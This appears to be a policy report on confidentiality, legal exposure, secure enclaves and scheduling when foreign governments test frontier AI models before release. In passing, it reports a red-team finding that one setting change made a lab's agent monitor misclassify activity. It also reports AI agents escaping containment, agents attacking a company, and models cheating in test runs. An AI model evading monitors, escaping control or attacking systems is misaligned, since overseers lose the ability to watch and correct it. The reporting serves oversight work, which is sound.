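Requesters can appeal to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which has mostly backed the government in comparable cases. The ICO let the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) withhold material about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment (*Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)*, 2025). It also accepted a refusal on national security grounds in a case about the 2024 general election, although the department had released part of the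 information during the investigation (*Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). These decisions don't bind the ICO in a case about a model. The argument for secrecy would weaken once the developer had fixed the flaw and released the model, because attackers could no longer exploit the flaw and competitors would gain less from it.

In this example, the finding is easiest to share with GCHQ, the recipient that American officials worry about most, and hardest for the public to obtain. A single official may send the document to GCHQ the same afternoon, but a citizen has to get past several exemptions to see it.

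### Where the promises are weakest

A developer that believes a foreign tester has broken a promise of confidentiality must first prove it, and everyone who knows what happened probably works for the tester. Even with proof, the developer may have no grounds to sue because the promise was made only in a memorandum.

If there was a contract, the developer can sue in England, where the Crown has no general immunity from contract claims. The court can award damages, but the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 bars it from issuing an injunction against the Crown in an ordinary civil claim. It can instead declare the developer's rights, and governments usually respect such declarations. But the developer mainly wants to stop a secret from spreading, and damages paid two years later don't do that. Damages would also be hard to calculate for a jailbreak that only GCHQ knew about.

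Suing at home is harder. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments from suits in American courts unless an exception applies, such as a waiver or a commercial activity. American judges decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. Because private firms like Irregular also test models for developers, a company could argue that AISI was acting commercially. AISI would reply that assessing threats to the nation is a core function of government.

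The EU has the most encouraging precedent. Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the European Commission evidence against his employer. The Commission handed over documents that allowed the company to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half his losses because he had done too little to protect himself. Developers might conclude that they should label their secrets carefully.

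Criminal penalties for leaks don't solve this problem, because the developer depends on the tester's own government to prosecute the tester's staff. The US Supreme Court held in 1979 that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. A prosecution under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 needs the consent of the Attorney General, or of the Director of Public Prosecutions if the leak would help criminals.

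Confidentiality is also at risk when people change jobs. Under its memoranda with the United States and Canada, Britain expects to exchange staff with both countries, and a visiting American at AISI might feel bound to tell colleagues at home about a threat to American hospitals. Officials also leave for industry. Onwurah wrote a letter asking about Matt Clifford, who had taken a senior role at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She asked what prevented anyone from sharing commercially valuable information obtained through the agency's work. Nothing suggests that Clifford did so, and ARIA doesn't test models, but OpenAI would have reason to ask the same question about a departing AISI tester.

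The national security exception is the biggest weakness, because it is part of the law and the developer can't easily negotiate it away. AISI could promise in a contract not to use section 19. If it broke that promise, the government would reply that, under the statute, the disclosure had breached no restriction. A court might try to hold the government to its promise, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

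American law is less reassuring than American officials might suppose. CAISI's confidentiality promises also have exceptions for any disclosure the law authorises, and classified testing makes it harder for a company to find out who has seen what. However, an American company has constitutional rights at home and can lobby and take legal action there.

### Whether the fear of losing access is enough

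Supporters of allied testing can concede most of this and reply that the main protection has always been the developers' ability to withdraw, not the law. AISI gets models because developers choose to provide them. If it leaked, or if GCHQ used a test model against somebody and the developer found out, the developer could stop cooperating that day without a lawsuit, and so could the others.

There is good evidence that Britain badly wants to keep its access. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold models back, and Narayan lobbied to reverse the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The government also uses its early access to argue for its role in international AI policy. Several years of privileged access to every leading American model are probably worth more to it than one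 jailbreak.

The most serious limit of the threat to withdraw access is that a developer can only punish what it discovers. A newspaper story about a leaked result would end AISI's access quickly, whereas a finding passed quietly to GCHQ under section 19 might go undiscovered for decades. The threat therefore deters public leaks better than secret use. It also deters AISI better than GCHQ, which has other sources and would suffer less from the loss of access, so it matters whether AISI can refuse a request from the intelligence services, and no published rule gives it that right.

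The reply is also weaker for some testers than for others. Unless it leaves the European market, a developer can't punish the AI Office by withholding a model, because the Commission has the legal power to examine it. A government that already expected to lose access, because of a trade dispute or pressure from Washington, would have less to lose from a leak. A developer with large contracts in the tester's country might hesitate to break off relations over a leak it couldn't prove.

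### Terms that would settle much of the dispute

Much of the disagreement persists because the contracts are secret. AISI and the developers could publish their standard secrecy clauses without revealing anything about a particular model. A freedom-of-information request for one template would also take much less work to answer than a request for every agreement with 14 organisations, and the commercial argument for withholding a clause that every company signs would be weak. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement for private auditors, mainly so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would help here too, because a government tester with one public set of terms couldn't quietly accept looser ones.

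A good confidentiality agreement would list the bodies that may receive the results and what each may use them for. It would keep the tester's findings confidential until the developer had repaired the flaw or a fixed period had passed, with an exception for urgent warnings. The tester would have to tell the developer when it used that exception or when a law required disclosure. If the agreement included an arbitration clause and an agreed sum for a breach, the developer would not have to prove its loss in a foreign court. Most countries enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 convention that Britain and the United States have both joined.

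Medicine regulators offer a model for exchanges between governments. The US Food and Drug Administration may share a company's confidential commercial information with a foreign regulator. The foreign regulator must first show in writing that it has the legal authority to protect the information and promise not to disclose it without permission. CAISI and AISI could exchange similar commitments and name the statutes that each relies on. Britain would have difficulty with this because a complete list would have to include section 19.

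A contract may be unable to fix that provision. Parliament could amend it so that material from model testing reaches GCHQ only for defence, or the government could publicly commit to that limit and let the intelligence services' watchdog check that it is kept. Either way, Britain's spies would lose a source they may value. If the government refused both, American developers would have to assume that GCHQ can legally obtain whatever they give AISI, and decide how much to hand over on that basis.

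## Whether technical arrangements can limit what a foreign tester learns

Since British law lets GCHQ obtain whatever AISI holds, a developer worried about British spies can try to limit how much it holds. The developer can keep the model on its own machines, watch the testers, or run the test inside sealed hardware. The arrangement also has to suit the government, which brings its own secrets to the test.

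### What each side hides

The developer wants to protect its weights, the model's hidden reasoning and the design of its safeguards, while the government wants to protect its test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the questions to a student who has seen the exam paper in advance.

Some test questions would also be dangerous if they leaked. Asking whether a model knows the hard step in making a pathogen reveals which step is hard, which officials may have learned from classified work. A list of such questions would show a foreign company what the government fears and how much it knows.

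Until recently, either the tester had to risk sending its questions to the developer's servers, or the developer had to risk sending its weights to the tester. For models without public weights, the tester has usually taken the risk.

### Interfaces, visits and copies

The simplest arrangement leaves the model on the developer's servers, and the developer promises not to keep the tester's questions. According to Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, such "zero-logging" protocols and strict contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. The tester can't easily check whether its questions are kept, so it has to rely on the developer's word.

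Giving a foreign tester access only through an interface protects the weights and most trade secrets. It does little to allay the fear that an intelligence service will use the model early, because anyone with the tester's password could ask for attack code without the developer seeing the request. As a compromise, the developer could record when each account was active and how much it was used, but not the text of its requests.

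Testers can instead work on the developer's premises. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this allows deeper access with better security, since remote testing often exposes passwords to the internet and to the tester's own network. On site, the developer can supply the computers, escort visitors and screen their notes before they leave. In American patent litigation, the other side's experts already read source code this way, on the owner's computers and without taking copies, and every inspection is logged. A British tester under these rules could not take attack code home or give GCHQ the password. But a government would be reluctant to ask classified questions, because the developer's machines would process them.

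Embedded testers get more access, using a company's internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee does. The known cases involve non-profit groups, not governments. In March 2026 one person from METR, which evaluates AI agents, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anybody without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

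That summer the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues count this as embedding too, but it was closer to a visit because the investigators could not query the model involved. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

Embedded testers learn some things by accident. They overhear conversations, see systems outside their remit, and hear things from employees that nobody would write down. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating them from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. They add that an evaluator under such restrictions might in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival at once. These restrictions are a good answer to commercial worries, but they don't help with an official on loan from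 an intelligence agency, who takes the knowledge back when the loan ends.

Nuclear inspection is a closer precedent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency go only to agreed points within a site, and the host state may send people to accompany them. The state must consent to each inspector by name, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer could ask for the same right to approve individual foreign testers, but the EU's rules do not give it that right over the Commission's experts. The American government might also want to approve testers, since showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States.

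If the government runs a copy of the model in its own facility, its test questions stay hidden from the developer, but the developer can't see what the government does with the model or whether it has made another copy. A developer would need to trust a foreign government about as much as it trusts its own before agreeing to this.

### The enclave trial of 2024

A secure enclave is meant to remove the need to choose between the two risks. It is a protected part of a computer's hardware that processes data while keeping it hidden even from the computer's owner. It also uses a key built into the hardware to sign a record of the software it is running. Before either side sends the enclave anything secret, this process, called attestation, lets each check that it will run only code both have approved.

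OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the steps:

1. Each side put its asset on its own server, with an invented mock version in the same format. Anthropic's asset was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with public weights, which stood in for one of its own. AISI's was five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio.
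2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the mock versions, and submitted it with rules on what could go in, what could come out and how it would run.
3. AISI and Anthropic each reviewed the program and the rules, could check the enclave's signed record, and gave their approval.
4. The servers sent the model and the questions, encrypted, to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud that used an Nvidia H100 chip and AMD's security technology.
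5. The enclave ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, and the software removed whatever data remained.

With everybody on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives the running time only as "under two hours". Neither figure indicates how long a real test would take, because this one put a handful of questions to a tiny model.

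The trial showed that a government and a company could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, but none of the material was secret. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally hide. Anthropic could see AISI's test code, which may reveal a lot about a tester's methods even when the questions stay hidden.

GPT-2 also fits easily on one chip, whereas a frontier model runs on many, and the timing of traffic between those chips could leak information about the model. Beers and Toner accept that the largest models will need a lot of engineering, but they write that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". Trask and colleagues, who ran the trial, list the timing leaks as a problem that still needs research, and their judgement seems safer. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety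 Research Priorities* still included secure evaluation infrastructure among its priorities.

Even with an enclave, the parties still have to trust the maker of the hardware and whoever checks the signed record, which in 2024 meant Nvidia and Microsoft. That would suit an American developer, but a foreign government with classified questions might be less comfortable relying on two companies subject to American law. The government could run the checking service itself, as anyone can, but it would probably still depend on American chips.

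### The 2026 trials

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American non-profit that works on AI auditing, had each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. The Singapore institute used its own private questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

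A foreign government has now tested an American company's model without either side revealing its secrets. But the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is small and Google had released it the year before, so these were not pre-deployment tests of a frontier model. The tests also do not show how well an enclave would work for a model that uses tools for hours.

Enclaves are also easy to set up badly. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical paper on the trials, explains that the hardware supplies only low-level guarantees, and engineers have to build the rest on top of them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's audit of a system that processes WhatsApp messages in enclaves, using the same AMD technology as the 2024 trial and Nvidia's equivalent for its chips. The firm found 28 problems, eight of which might have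 let an attacker get past the privacy protections. The audit describes how the main problems were fixed, but a foreign intelligence service is the kind of attacker that would look for others. The US government is still interested in the method, and CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

How much an enclave reassures opponents of foreign testing depends on what comes out of it. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers to its questions. If a hacking test worked the same way, the tester would hold any attack code the model wrote. An intelligence service could slip in a question about a real program without the developer seeing it, since the developer approves the code that runs in the enclave but not the questions. If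 the two sides agreed that only scores may leave the enclave, the tester would learn how capable the model is without getting anything it could use in an attack.

| Arrangement | Are the government's questions hidden? | Leaks it prevents | Leaks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface without logs | Only if the developer keeps its promise | Weights, most trade secrets | Early use of the model, unknown software flaws, ways round the safeguards |
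| Visit to the developer | No | Weights, unsupervised use, attack code leaving the building | Whatever the tester remembers |
| Embedded testers | No | The same as for a visit, if the same rules apply | Whatever the tester remembers, including more trade secrets |
| Copy in a government facility | Yes | None without further controls | All of them |
| Enclave that returns full answers | Yes | Weights, use outside approved runs | Flaws and attack code in the answers |
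| Enclave that returns only scores | Yes | Weights, flaws, attack code | The result, and which jailbreaks worked |

### What RUSI's framework recommends

The most detailed guidance on controlling outside testers comes from the British defence institute RUSI. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, and received financial support from Google. It lists ways each of seven kinds of access could go wrong, such as theft of the model, jailbreaks, stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after a test ends.

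They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Asking the model questions is among the least dangerous overall, but they still rate it "high" for jailbreaks. They call these ratings indicative because there is little public evidence about real incidents.

The proposal lists controls for each risk and assigns them either to the developer alone or to both sides. Developers would keep weights in enclaves or in systems that don't allow data export, and would make passwords expire automatically. The two sides together would screen staff, record and review sessions, and agree when testers must destroy data. Testers who discovered a dangerous ability would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours.

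The framework covers only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, so it has almost nothing specific to foreign government testers. RUSI's later commentary on the American executive order also treats access by governments as a separate matter. The nearest thing to a recommendation is that British, American and European rules should be compatible, so that evaluators who work across borders don't face contradictory requirements.

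Many of the controls would suit AISI or ENISA anyway. Expiring passwords would stop a colleague at an intelligence agency from using an old test account, and session records would let an auditor see who had used the model. But Hurel and colleagues mostly treat hostile states as outsiders who might break into an evaluator or steal its passwords, whereas American critics of foreign testing worry about an authorised tester passing information to its own government. Staff screening would do little to prevent that, because the government that vets AISI's staff is the one the critics distrust. Recording sessions would be more useful, but a government with classified questions would object to being recorded. The framework largely avoids this conflict by leaving governments out.

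### Agents, and what testers remember

Enclaves are much better suited to testing a model on a fixed list of questions than to testing agents. On AISI's Zero Energy network, an attempt ran for hours, and the model chose its own actions. An enclave can prove that it ran only approved code, but nobody can approve commands that a model hasn't written yet. The two sides could approve the practice network instead, but it would have to sit inside the sealed hardware or connect to it, and any connection could leak information.

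Sealing a test also does nothing to contain the model. An enclave keeps outsiders from seeing the test, but the accidents of 2026 happened because agents escaped. If the developer can't see the test, one fewer party can notice an escape.

Returning only scores works badly for agents too, because a tester usually has to read the record of a run to find out whether the model cheated. Writing about a joint exercise on agents, the AI Security Institute also says that traditional methods do not give reliable insight into how agents behave. Testers have to keep adjusting the set-up, and a thorough test would be very slow if each change needed new approval from both sides and took about half an hour, as the 2024 trial did.

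Technical arrangements can't stop a tester from passing on a finding. If AISI learns that a model can take over a well-defended network, an official can tell GCHQ in one sentence, however carefully the developer secured the weights. Governments test models to learn such things, so a developer that can't accept this should refuse the test. Testers also learn more generally how a company's defences work. Anthropic writes that sustained collaboration gives outside teams "deep system expertise" and helps them find more complex weaknesses, and that it has kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. That expertise would also help someone who wanted to get past the safeguards later.

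The arrangement should therefore depend on the test. Biology tests are the best suited to an enclave, because many consist of short questions, the questions themselves may be dangerous, and a score is often enough. Somebody would still have to show that an enclave works for a frontier model before a developer could rely on one for these tests.

For hacking agents, supervised work on the developer's premises is probably the better choice, with the tester bringing its own practice network. It needs no new technology, and it would prevent unsupervised use of the model and the removal of attack code, two of the leaks that worry American officials most. AISI would have to send staff to California, do without its classified questions and let the company screen its notes. The screening might be the hardest part to accept, because the developer could use it to hold back findings it didn't like, so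 the two sides would need to agree in advance on what the developer may remove.

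## What a developer can do when two governments want different things

The White House may tell a developer to delay a test even after the developer has agreed on secure terms with AISI. The US government can forbid a company to give a model to foreigners, and the European Commission can require access to a model once its developer sells it in the EU. Within those limits, the developer decides whether to allow testing, but it has to guess what either government will do next.

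### How much force each demand carries

| Demand | Legal force | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI asks for a test | None | No penalty, but bad press and more support for a British law |
| The White House asks a developer to hold a model back | None | No stated penalty, but officials may turn to export controls |
| The US framework under the June 2026 order | Voluntary | The developer loses its say over early partners and may not learn how officials rate its model |
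| The Commission requires access to a model on the EU market | Binding | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| The Commerce Department requires an export licence | Binding at once | Criminal and civil penalties |

AISI can only ask developers to submit their models for testing, and Anthropic faced no penalty when it withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

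A request from the White House has no more legal force than one from AISI, but OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June because of one, according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*, a Reuters story. OpenAI had just seen that the government could go further than a request. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had given Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users (law firm HSF Kramer, 2026). Anthropic has even less room to refuse, because it has committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to a 26 June letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

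The framework is voluntary on paper, but Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that it was never going to stay that way. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so a developer has to take part to learn whether its model is covered, and those who take part help to choose which partners get early access. A developer that thinks the government is bluffing could still decline, but Reddy doubts that any will after what happened to Anthropic. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court, according to its text in the Federal Register. A developer whose review overran, or whose secrets leaked, would have to rely on its own agreement with the testers or on other laws.

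The European Commission can act only after consultation and a formal decision, which makes it slow. An export-control order takes effect immediately. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can cost a company $1 million and send an individual to prison for up to 20 years. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and had its models back in 18 days, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by negotiating. One case is limited evidence for this, since a smaller company might have had less to offer.

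An American ban and a European demand could conflict, but they didn't in 2026 because the Commerce Department lifted its order on 30 June, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. If Washington issued a similar order today for a model already on sale in Europe, the developer could not obey both the order and a European demand. It would probably obey Washington, since its managers are subject to American criminal law, and tell the Commission that it had no lawful way to comply. The Commission could then threaten to take the model off the European market, but the American order would already have removed it.

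### What developers have promised

A developer could reduce this guesswork by publishing criteria for foreign testers. Anthropic's published commitments mostly concern its own government. Besides the early access and research support it promised US partners in June, the company committed to giving fast warning of serious jailbreaks and working on common standards, according to GovCon Wire. It made none of these commitments to a foreign government. About foreign partners, Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with Washington to widen access to Mythos 5.

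Google's non-binding memorandum with Britain doesn't list what another country would have to do to get the same access as AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's access, according to Mint. Trust is a sensible basis for a first test, but Japan's institute can't tell from that explanation how to qualify.

A developer could base its criteria for testers on the weaknesses in the current arrangements. It could require every tester to name the people with accounts, keep records of each run, report an escape within hours and limit in writing what may reach an intelligence service. If it applied the same criteria to AISI, ENISA and everyone else, a refusal would look less political. Britain would struggle to meet the limit on intelligence sharing, because its law lets AISI pass anything to GCHQ. Some developers may prefer to have no criteria, since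 a government that met them all would be hard to turn down.

### Three schedules for one release

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 an American developer has a finished model with strong hacking ability and plans to release it 45 days later, on 18 February. The US government takes its full 30 days, AISI asks for 21, and the AI Office asks for access.

AISI made 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, and tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. Its 12 attempts on the Zero Energy network must have overlapped, because at the median of 15.4 hours they would have taken almost eight days one after another. Help Net Security gives a median of 42.6 hours for the slower GPT-6 Astra, so 12 attempts in a row would take about 21 days, longer than any test campaign AISI has published. After the escapes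 in July, AISI has good reason to run fewer attempts at a time and watch each one.

Suppose also that a serious weakness in the model's safeguards takes 18 days to repair, which is how long Anthropic's models were restricted in June.

| Schedule | Release if nobody finds a serious weakness | Release if a tester finds one on its last day | Who can see unrepaired flaws before release | Promise at risk |
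|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, US first | 24 February | 14 March | US officials from 4 January, AISI from 3 February | The launch date |
| In parallel | 18 February | 21 February | Both from 4 January | Any American request to go first |
| Findings only | 18 February | 21 February | US officials, and Britain as far as the summary goes | AISI's agreement on access before release |

If the tests run one after another, the delay can grow from six days to 24. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer must also finish its own risk assessment two weeks before release. For a release on 24 February, the assessment is due on 10 February, when AISI is only a week into its work. A developer that wanted to include AISI's results could not release before 10 March.

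Running both tests at once removes most of the delay, and AISI would finish on 25 January, early enough for the developer to fix any problems it found. According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president, told reporters in November that the AI Act obliges developers to use outside experts to test very capable models. AISI's test might also meet that requirement, if the EU's AI Office accepted a foreign government's institute as an outside expert.

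The Americans would lose their head start on repairs, however. It isn't publicly known whether the developer would also have broken a promise. The White House reportedly withdrew its request in October, but nobody has said whether AISI is one of the "trusted partners" that come after the government under the June order. Britain has repairs to make too, and they would start a month later if it waited for the Americans. Two pilots with frontier models had identified more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems by October, according to NDTV Profit.

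Sharing only findings is quick and exposes the flaws to the fewest people. AISI would get a summary on 3 February, 15 days before release, and could test the public version afterwards. But the Americans would decide what the summary contained, and could leave out anything learned from the classified benchmark and any software flaw their own agencies wanted to keep using.

In all three cases the developer can lawfully tell the AI Office to wait until release, because the office has no clear right to a model that isn't yet on the market. Delaying after release is risky. ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months after its limited release, and the same wait would put a European test in mid-May. The developer would do better to offer a date in January, such as the day of launch, than to wait for a formal decision.

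Much of the conflict depends on how long the American review takes. The rejected May draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A 90-day review would end on 4 April, 45 days after the planned launch. If the review took 14 days, AISI could test after the Americans and finish on 8 February, ten days before the launch.

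The developer can also start earlier. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to consider building the government's 30 days into their timetables. This developer would have had to hand over the model on 11 December to fit in both tests and a repair. That conflicts with a request officials reportedly made in August to see models as close to release as possible.

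A better schedule would split the work by subject. The case for American priority rests on software flaws, so AISI could test biology and safeguards against biological misuse from 4 January, on a version with its hacking filters still on. It could start testing hacking on 3 February, after the Americans finish. If that took four days, as in November, the developer would have 11 days left before launch. Neither government would get everything it asked for, but the Americans would keep their month and AISI would test the model before its release.

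### Whether voluntary access will last

Such a schedule works only if American officials let the developer keep to it. When Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed AISI's access in October, he would not guarantee that it would last. He was confident about the latest models because of "the conversations we've had". He said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit. Access that depended on lobbying and a royal event could end when the people involved change.

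An unrelated dispute between governments could also disrupt testing by a foreign government. In December 2025 the White House suspended a non-binding agreement with Britain on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy, which the two governments had signed during Trump's state visit three months earlier. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Britain had to make "significant progress" in trade talks before the agreement could resume, according to the Slovak news agency SITA. American officials were reportedly frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods. The suspension didn't end testing, as AISI still tested Mythos Preview four months later, but it shows that this administration will withhold cooperation on AI to get concessions on other issues.

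After the US restrictions of June 2026, delegates from national AI safety institutes meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US information before Washington took similar action, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, told Yoo that tighter American and Chinese controls could reshape global access to the technology. The restrictions also gave countries such as Canada another reason to want their own AI.

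Home-grown models would protect a country's banks and hospitals from losing a service overnight, but they would help its testers much less. AISI could learn nothing from a British model about what the next American one can do, and people could still use the American one to attack British networks. Still, the prospect of losing customers gives American developers, and politicians who care about their sales, a reason to keep allies happy. Five Democratic US senators made that argument in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They wrote that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. They added that the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because an American one refused too many of its requests.

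Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in June. It has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect that information, according to HSF Kramer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advises companies to consider controls of this kind. A developer that can tell Americans from foreigners can obey an order against foreigners without cutting off American customers. The next such order would therefore have fewer drawbacks for Washington, which may make one more likely.

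Voluntary access has continued through every disruption so far, and the gap over Mythos 5.1 may have been a single decision. AISI plans to run Zero Energy on models from other companies, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Whether Anthropic supplies a model before its release will be better evidence of continued access than ministers' statements. Based on events in 2026, access will probably continue for most models but occasionally fail for an important one, with little warning.

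### Ways to make access more secure

A treaty would bind governments as well as companies. Two or more countries could promise each other's testers access on fixed terms. Burnham hopes his G20 plan will lead to roughly this, with many countries taking part. But a treaty on frontier models would have little effect without the United States, which needs one least. Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" in September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A treaty between Britain and the United States alone would avoid that complaint, but it would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

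Britain could act alone by passing a law. In July 2025 a minister answered a question about mandatory testing before release by promising AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament. The government also said it would put its testing body on a statutory footing, though MLex reported that the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told lawmakers the tests themselves might stay voluntary. Narayan has since defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek. A statute could forbid the sale of a model in Britain until AISI has tested it, which the EU's act doesn't do. The best objection is that Parliament can't overrule an American export order. If Washington blocked the testing, the developer would have to stay out of Britain, and British companies would lose a tool for defending themselves while criminals elsewhere could still use it against them.

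Ministers could instead write access into a trade deal or a government contract. A trade deal involves the government that can block access, but it ties testing to the other issues under negotiation, and in December 2025 AI cooperation stopped because of food and industrial standards. A contract to supply AI to British departments would bind the developer more firmly than a memorandum, since the British government could end it if test access stopped. But it would not bind the US government, which was the obstacle in September, and it would leave the British government judging the safety of a product that its own departments depended on.

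The most direct remedy is a published American rule on which allies may test, when they may start and what they must promise. The five senators asked for much of this. They wanted the administration to set out its standards and legal authority, the officials responsible, a way for companies to appeal, and how it would avoid cutting off allied users. They thought only a statute would ultimately be durable enough. A rule could also meet Seoul's request by requiring notice to allied institutes before the government restricts a model.

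A published list of allies would offend the countries left off it. The United States has just abandoned such a list, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for the purchase of advanced chips. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule and formally scrapped it on 16 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The replacement still singles out five countries for licences, but its main test is who will use the computing power, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

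A rule on testing could likewise approve particular institutes that meet published conditions. AISI and Japan's institute could both qualify without Washington having to rank Britain above Japan. A later administration could repeal the rule, as happened with the chip tiers, but it would have to do so in public. That would be an improvement on September 2026, when the White House had not announced a request and British officials were left to confirm it to reporters.
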